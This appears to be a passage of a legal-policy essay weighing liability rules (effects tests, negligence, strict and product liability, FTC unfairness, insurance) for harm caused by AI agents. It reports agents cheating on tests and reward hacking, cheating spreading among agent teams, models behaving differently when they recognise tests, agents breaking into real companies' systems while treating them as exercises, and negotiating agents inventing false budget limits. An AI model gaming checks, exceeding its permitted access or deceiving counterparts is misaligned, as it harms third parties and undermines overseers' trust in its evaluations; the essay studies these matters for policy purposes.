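Estimates of cheating depend heavily on how it is counted. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful attempts, respectively. In his own audit, 37.1 percent of passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. These figures are not directly comparable because the audits covered different models and counted different things. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a figure of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 in a separate set of tests.

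NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its counts are detections by its current tool, not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a partial solution by planting shortcuts in its tasks, so that software can record when an agent takes one. This avoids relying on a human or AI judge, but it measures only the shortcuts someone thought to plant.

Task difficulty and the behavior of other agents also affect how often an agent cheats. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 percent for agents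 with a cheating neighbor and 2 percent for the rest. A business that runs agents in teams could therefore see far more cheating than a test of single agents would predict.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes this as a problem for OpenAI's own evaluations, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. The difference matters for liability because better training should also reduce harm in real use, while noticing a test would not. The reverse is also dangerous, as in Anthropic's incidents, where the models treated real companies as part of an exercise.

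Developers could also train models specifically to do well on the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test reflects anything more than that training. A legal limit of, say, 1 percent cheating on a named test would further tempt developers to train for the test, much as they program the four-fifths rule into their software. Gray Swan makes this harder by keeping its test questions private. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

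The figures of 8,000 and 41,000 therefore illustrate scale and are not forecasts. In a lawsuit, a sample of the defendant's transcripts from real use would be better evidence. Test scores would still help a plaintiff show that the defendant had reason to investigate.

### Harms too rare to count

Hiring software makes thousands of similar decisions, so an analyst can measure its error rate. The gravest harms from an AI agent may happen once. Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times without a serious incident. The highest rate that is still consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of p for which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

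(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

The clean record rules out rates above about 0.03 percent, but a rate just below that would produce nearly 300 serious incidents in a million runs. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted at least 10 hours, and 3 million runs of that length would take about 3,400 years of running time. A large developer could run many at once, but every run would have to resemble real use.

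After a serious harm, a plaintiff may not need to show how often such harm occurs. A company whose database an agent deleted can prove its loss from that one event. But a court that doesn't require statistics is applying little of disparate impact law, and other rules that don't require intent are better suited to single accidents.

Before a serious harm occurs, the court would have to rely on smaller incidents as warnings. That might work for the kind of recklessness Anthropic found, in which the models pursued only the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal evidence. But an agent that secretly pursued its own goal might leave no record of small incidents before a large one.

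Another weakness is that a disparate impact case usually begins after someone has lost a job or a loan. That delay is tolerable because a judge can award back pay and order the employer to replace the model before the next round of hiring, but no court order can recall stolen data once it has spread. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

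### How much a plaintiff could see

Even Anthropic missed one of its own incidents, the January one involving Opus 4.6, when it searched for them in July. It found that incident in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

Outsiders know less, as a METR review from that autumn shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed whether Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the company was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do worse. But they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and they doubted its methods would have detected a higher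 risk.

They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A plaintiff with only the public version would have started with too favorable a view of the monitoring and no way to correct it.

Anthropic gave METR more access for a separate review of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

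Discovery could give a plaintiff some of this access without the company's consent. A judge might seal trade secrets, but the defendant could not veto the conclusions of the plaintiff's expert. But the plaintiff first has to know whom to sue. According to Faisal, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were involved. A smaller victim might notice a break-in and never learn that an AI agent carried it out. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its four incidents. A law requiring companies to send such notices and keep the transcripts would probably help plaintiffs more than a favorable burden of proof.

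## Comparing the effects test with other rules that do without intent

A legislature that wants companies to pay for unintended harm by AI can draw on law other than Title VII. American courts have long awarded damages for accidents, and a federal agency can already act against business practices because of their effects. The table compares these rules with an effects test modeled on disparate impact.

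| Rule | Role of intent | What the injured person or agency must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects test | None | A practice causes more harm than some baseline; the defendant must then justify it | It needs a baseline and many similar cases |
| Negligence | None | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, which caused the harm | Victims lose if no known precaution would have helped |
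| Strict liability for dangerous activities | None, except for punitive damages | The activity is abnormally dangerous and caused the harm | Courts apply it to few activities |
| Product liability for bad design | None | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | It mostly covers injuries and property damage |
| Employer's liability | The agent's intent matters if the wrong requires it | An agent did something wrong in the course of its work | Software is not legally an employee |
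| FTC unfairness | None | Substantial injury is likely, consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and benefits do not outweigh it | Victims cannot sue |

### Whether to ignore the software's intent

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) makes the general case for rules like these. Many laws make liability depend on a state of mind, and software has no intentions in the human sense. A company might therefore escape liability by having software do something the company would be liable for if a person did it. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by holding the people who design, deploy and use AI to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of their state of mind.

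Ayres and Balkin also explain why some laws do require a guilty state of mind. A politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. With a lower standard, people might be afraid to say true things. Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model has no such fear and no liberty to protect. If a user asks for a list of someone's crimes and the model invents some, they would judge the developer by whether it took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output.

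The weakness of this argument is that the threat of liability can frighten developers even if it can't frighten models. A developer worried about lawsuits might make its model refuse to discuss politicians at all, and users would lose accurate information. Ayres and Balkin answer that existing law does not give speech extra protection just because listeners want to hear it. That may be right as law, but users would still lose the information.

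Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They point out that courts already find intent without looking inside a mind. A Virginia farmer who said he had signed away his land as a joke had to sell it, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Corporations have no minds, but courts convict them of crimes by attributing their employees' knowledge to them. In the same way, Gervais and Nay would let a court treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, while the people behind the system remained liable. The case for doing so would be stronger if the system:

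- acted on its own initiative
- kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- had a design that encouraged people to rely on it
- behaved in ways nobody could explain
- worked in a sensitive setting, such as health care

They support this with two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build server software while the test environment introduced failures, and it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents used tactics that nobody had given them, such as inventing budget limits.

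The server experiment shows persistence, but an agent can persist toward a harmless goal without intending the damage it causes. The negotiations are better evidence of intent, because the false statements served the agents' goals. The lack of an explanation is the least convincing factor. It is a good reason to ease the victim's burden of proof, but not evidence that the system acted on purpose.

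The two positions are closer than they first appear, because where a rule requires intent, Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume that an AI system intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The choice matters most when a finding of intent brings a harsher remedy. Suppose a hiring agent persistently ranks women low. If a court treated that as intentional discrimination under Title VII, the employer could owe damages for emotional distress and would lose the business necessity defense, even though nobody at the company wanted the result. Treating such cases as intentional would remove much of the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

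### Negligence

A company is negligent if it fails to take the care that a reasonable company would take. Judges often explain this with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Omitting a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A $2 million safeguard would reduce the chance to 0.02 percent.

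expected harm without the safeguard = 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million

expected harm with the safeguard = 0.02% × $10 billion = $2 million

The safeguard would prevent $8 million of expected harm for $2 million, so it would be negligent to leave it out.

Under an effects test, the company would have to justify running the agent without the safeguard, whereas in a negligence case the victims have to identify the safeguard and show that it would have prevented their loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance, warns in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this will be very difficult, partly because courts do not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution. So if a developer does everything known to help and its agent still causes a disaster, the victims bear the loss.

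A negligence claim over the open internet connection in Anthropic's 2026 tests would be fairly strong, because isolating a test environment is an ordinary precaution. A victim would have more trouble showing how the company could have trained a less reckless model at the time.

Negligence also fits discrimination poorly because courts usually do not award damages for carelessly causing a purely financial loss, such as the wages a rejected applicant would have earned.

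### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts apply this rule to activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Weil would extend the rule to advanced AI systems whose behavior developers cannot predict or control. More than a billion people use AI, so a court could hardly call its use uncommon. Weil's argument is stronger against the few companies that train the most capable models. But the traditional rule is about physical harm, so it might not cover stolen data. Weil suggests that legislatures specify which AI harms the rule covers, which would avoid both problems.

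Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability gives companies a reason to invent new precautions. Under a negligence rule, a company is liable for omitting known precautions, so a company that meets the industry's standard gains little by exceeding it. Under strict liability, a company saves money by preventing harm, whatever method it uses. Judges also don't have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology they may not understand.

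His most original proposal concerns harms too large for any company to pay for. He imagines an agent that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, doing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

expected harm = 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

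Weil would award the victims $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each. No court could collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe, so he would charge the company for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals it.

Current law makes such an award difficult. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil's award is 200 times the victims' actual loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the loss would satisfy the Constitution, and a legislature cannot override that ruling. The Court upheld an award of 526 times the loss in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage, but that defendant had acted in bad faith.

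The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2 percent. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. That is true, but people who have just heard about an accident may overestimate the chance of a worse one.

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose strict liability or no-fault schemes for cases where nobody can separate what a person contributed from what the AI did. A no-fault fund would pay victims faster than a lawsuit. But if every company paid the same amount into it, none would save money by making its own system safer.

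### Product liability and alternative designs

Product liability is the closest parallel to the third stage of a disparate impact case. Under the leading American test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks. The alternative could be a rival model or a missing safeguard, as it could under an effects test.

The two rules differ on alternatives that nobody had proposed before the harm occurred. Under Title VII, an alternative that first appears at trial may not help people the employer has already rejected, but under product liability, the manufacturer owes damages if a safer design was feasible when it sold the product, even if nobody had suggested it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to look for safer designs before selling a product, much as Black and colleagues want companies to look for less discriminatory models.

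Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service rather than a product, but that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to it, killed himself. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Gervais and Nay note that the judge focused on the product's design and did not need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious. The ruling came before trial, so it did not establish that the design was defective.

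The European Union's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim normally has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is so complex. That presumption would help someone harmed by a model that even its developer cannot explain.

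The directive covers a much narrower range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the loss of data they did not use for work. The companies that Claude models broke into could not claim under it, and neither could a rejected job applicant.

A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped claimants recover some other losses. According to Gervais and Nay, it included a presumption of causation that defendants could rebut. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which leaves those claims mainly to each country's own law.

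### An employer's liability for its agents

An employer normally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit while doing their jobs, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits someone, the victim has to prove the driver's carelessness but not the company's. Some scholars would make companies liable for AI agents in the same way, with the software taking the place of the employee. This differs from *Mobley v. Workday*, where the alleged agent is a software company that works for employers.

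Gervais and Nay argue that a company's liability should generally increase as it gives an agent more freedom. A company that tells software to negotiate the best terms it can get has chosen to run the risk that the software will lie. This seems right, because the company benefits from a good deal and can narrow the instructions.

To decide when software has done something wrong, Ayres and Balkin would apply the standard that governs a person doing the same work. That is workable if an agent deletes a client's records or gives bad legal advice, but less helpful for work that no person does, such as ranking a million résumés overnight. An effects test has the advantage there because nobody has to imagine how a careful person would do it.

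It may also be unclear who the employer is. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) suggests that the answer should depend on how the user and the agent worked together. If the user treated the agent as a simple tool, ordinary product liability would apply. If they planned the harmful action together, their case would be closer to that of two people acting in concert.

Companies sometimes blame the software. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about refunds, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Because the statute only removes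 a defense, a victim still needs another rule that makes the company liable.

### The FTC's unfairness test

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces a general effects test. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair business practices, and a practice can be unfair even if nobody meant any harm. The agency has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

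Selbst and Barocas (2023), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the FTC could use its unfairness test against discriminatory AI. The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) summarizes their case. Selbst and Barocas give the example of a phone whose facial recognition works badly for some demographic groups. The laws on jobs, housing and credit do not apply to the phone, but the unfairness test could. The FTC can pursue both the vendor and the company that uses its product, so it would not have to prove that one was the other's agent. The FTC can also act before anyone is injured.

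The FTC's weighing of harms against benefits resembles the second and third stages of a disparate impact case. According to The Regulatory Review, the FTC can look at the harmful feature separately from the whole product. The phone's maker would have to show that the benefits depend on the facial recognition that causes the harm, not just that phones are useful.

Selbst and Barocas would also count damage to a group's social standing as a substantial injury. That part of their argument is riskier, because the FTC has traditionally looked for harm to people's money, health or safety, and has said that subjective harm is not ordinarily enough.

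The agency has used the test against AI at least once. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had unfairly used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves and disproportionately affected people of color. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years.

People harmed by an unfair practice cannot sue under the FTC Act. The FTC can order a company to stop, but it usually can't fine the company for a first violation. The FTC also bears the whole burden of proof, including the comparison of the practice's harms and benefits. Its priorities also change, as its retreat from disparate impact cases in lending shows.

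The FTC is nevertheless investigating AI companies. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to growing public concern about the risks of the most advanced models. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena was 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

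The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law, and the case may not be based on unfairness. The same statute bans deception, so the FTC could argue that a company misled customers about its safeguards, which would make the case about the company's statements rather than its models' behavior. Curi also notes that the focus on Anthropic seems to fit the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. Whether or not the warning was fair, a rule that only one agency can enforce is easier to use selectively, or to ignore, than one that any victim can enforce.

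### When a company cannot pay

Liability for damages has little effect on a company that could never pay them. Suppose the company with the risky agent has $1 billion in assets. If the $10 billion disaster happens, the victims can collect at most $1 billion.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
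| Expected payment by the company | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

Under strict liability, the safeguard would cost the company $2 million and save it $0.8 million, so a company that cared only about profit would leave it out. The company would need more than $2.5 billion in assets for the safeguard to save more than it cost. Negligence gives the company slightly more reason to buy the safeguard, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The safeguard would then save the company the full $1 million, which is still only half its cost. An effects test enforced through damages would have the same problem. Many companies would buy the safeguard anyway, but they would do it to protect their reputation or because their managers do not want to cause a disaster, rather than because of liability.

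#### Insurance

If the law required the company to insure against the full $10 billion, a policy priced at the expected loss would cost $10 million without the safeguard and $2 million with it. The $8 million saving would easily justify the safeguard. Even $3 billion of coverage would be enough, because the safeguard would reduce the premium by $2.4 million.

This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists and roughly estimate how much it helps. Weil would require more coverage for more dangerous models, and would not let a company deploy one unless it could buy a policy or set aside enough of its own money. He sees the insurer as a second, more cautious decision-maker. But if insurers cannot estimate the risk, they may refuse to cover any advanced model, and the requirement would become a ban on deploying them.

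#### Fines and punitive damages

A regulator can fine a company for omitting the safeguard even if no disaster occurs. Under strict liability, the company gains $1.2 million by leaving the safeguard out. If inspectors would catch one such company in four, a fine above $4.8 million would remove the gain, and a company with $1 billion could pay it. But the regulator would have to know about the safeguard in advance, so fines do little to encourage new ones.

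Weil's punitive damages would not require that knowledge, but they depend on smaller accidents. Suppose such accidents are 20 times as likely as the disaster, and the safeguard reduces both risks by the same proportion. A $500 million award after each small accident would cost the company an expected $10 million without the safeguard and $2 million with it, equal to the expected harm to others in each case. If small accidents are rare, or the company finds a way to prevent only those, the incentive disappears. Weil acknowledges both possibilities but sees no strong reason to expect either.

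#### Prior approval

A regulator could also forbid the release until the company installs the safeguard. The company would then compare the $2 million cost with all its profit from the agent. This works even if the company has no assets, but the regulator's review would have costs too. The safeguard's benefit exceeds its cost by $6 million, so a review that cost more than that in delay and paperwork would do more harm than good. If the possible disaster would cause $1 trillion of harm, with the same probabilities, the safeguard would prevent $800 million of expected harm, and a much slower review could be worthwhile.

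These measures work only if someone can find the company. In a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that negligence, strict liability, product liability and the rules on agents and enterprises all fail when an AI agent has no identifiable developer or deployer. She would borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars by requiring registration, proof of funds and a way to suspend an agent. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also proposes registration. Registration would help victims of a legitimate business trace its agents, but criminals would presumably not register theirs.

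### Designing agents to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties of their own. Agents would not need rights to have these duties. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when users order them to. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could recognize a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

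O'Keefe and colleagues accept that liability after the fact is useful but doubt it is enough where the stakes are high. Illegal conduct may be hard to detect, its cause may be hard to prove, and companies may arrange their finances so they cannot pay. Governments are often immune from lawsuits. They are therefore most enthusiastic about testing AI agents before a government deploys them, and allowing only those that pass.

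On legal duties that depend on what an agent knew or intended, O'Keefe and colleagues are closer to Gervais and Nay. They suggest that a court could treat an agent as knowing any information it had been given, or could use its written reasoning as evidence of why it acted. Anthropic's doubts about Mythos 5's statements are a reason to be cautious about relying on written reasoning.

The proposal suits clear prohibitions, such as the ban on breaking into a stranger's computer. An agent that followed that rule even when it thought it was in a test would have avoided the 2026 incidents. But passing an approval test would not guarantee the same behavior in real use.

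The proposal is less useful against disparate impact. An agent that reads one résumé and rejects the applicant usually can't detect anything illegal in that decision. The violation shows up only across many applicants, so the agent would need data on all of them and the ability to change its own method. The employer is better able to collect that data and change the method.

### Whether liability without fault would deter useful AI

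The main objection to strict liability is that it may stop companies from releasing systems that do more good than harm. Weil discusses a version of this objection by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. Suppose a medical AI would earn its developer $5 million, give patients and researchers another $20 million of benefits they do not pay for, and cause $8 million of expected harm. Society would gain a net $17 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $3 million, so it would not release the system.

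Weil first answers that the government should pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A subsidy of just over $3 million would get the medical AI released without making its victims bear the cost. This is a good answer in principle, but officials would have to identify the useful systems and find the money. If they failed, patients would lose the $20 million of benefits.

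He also argues that liability often makes a system safer instead of keeping it off the market. If a $1 million safeguard would reduce the expected harm from $8 million to $2 million, the developer would still make $2 million after paying for the safeguard and the remaining harm. This answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on a government program, but it works only if an affordable safeguard exists.

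Finally, Weil thinks regulation would discourage innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk, because officials know less than developers about which precautions are worth their cost. That is plausible for precautions that only the developer understands, but less persuasive for simple ones, such as isolating a test environment, which a regulator could require without much expertise.

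Under a negligence rule, a careful developer could release the medical AI without paying for the $8 million of harm, but the people it hurt would get nothing. Ayres and Balkin suggest a similar compromise for copyright, in which AI companies that take specified steps to prevent copying would not be liable. An effects test would also be easier on the developer than strict liability, because the developer could defend the system by showing that it served a real medical need. It would then lose only if it had refused a less harmful way to meet that need.
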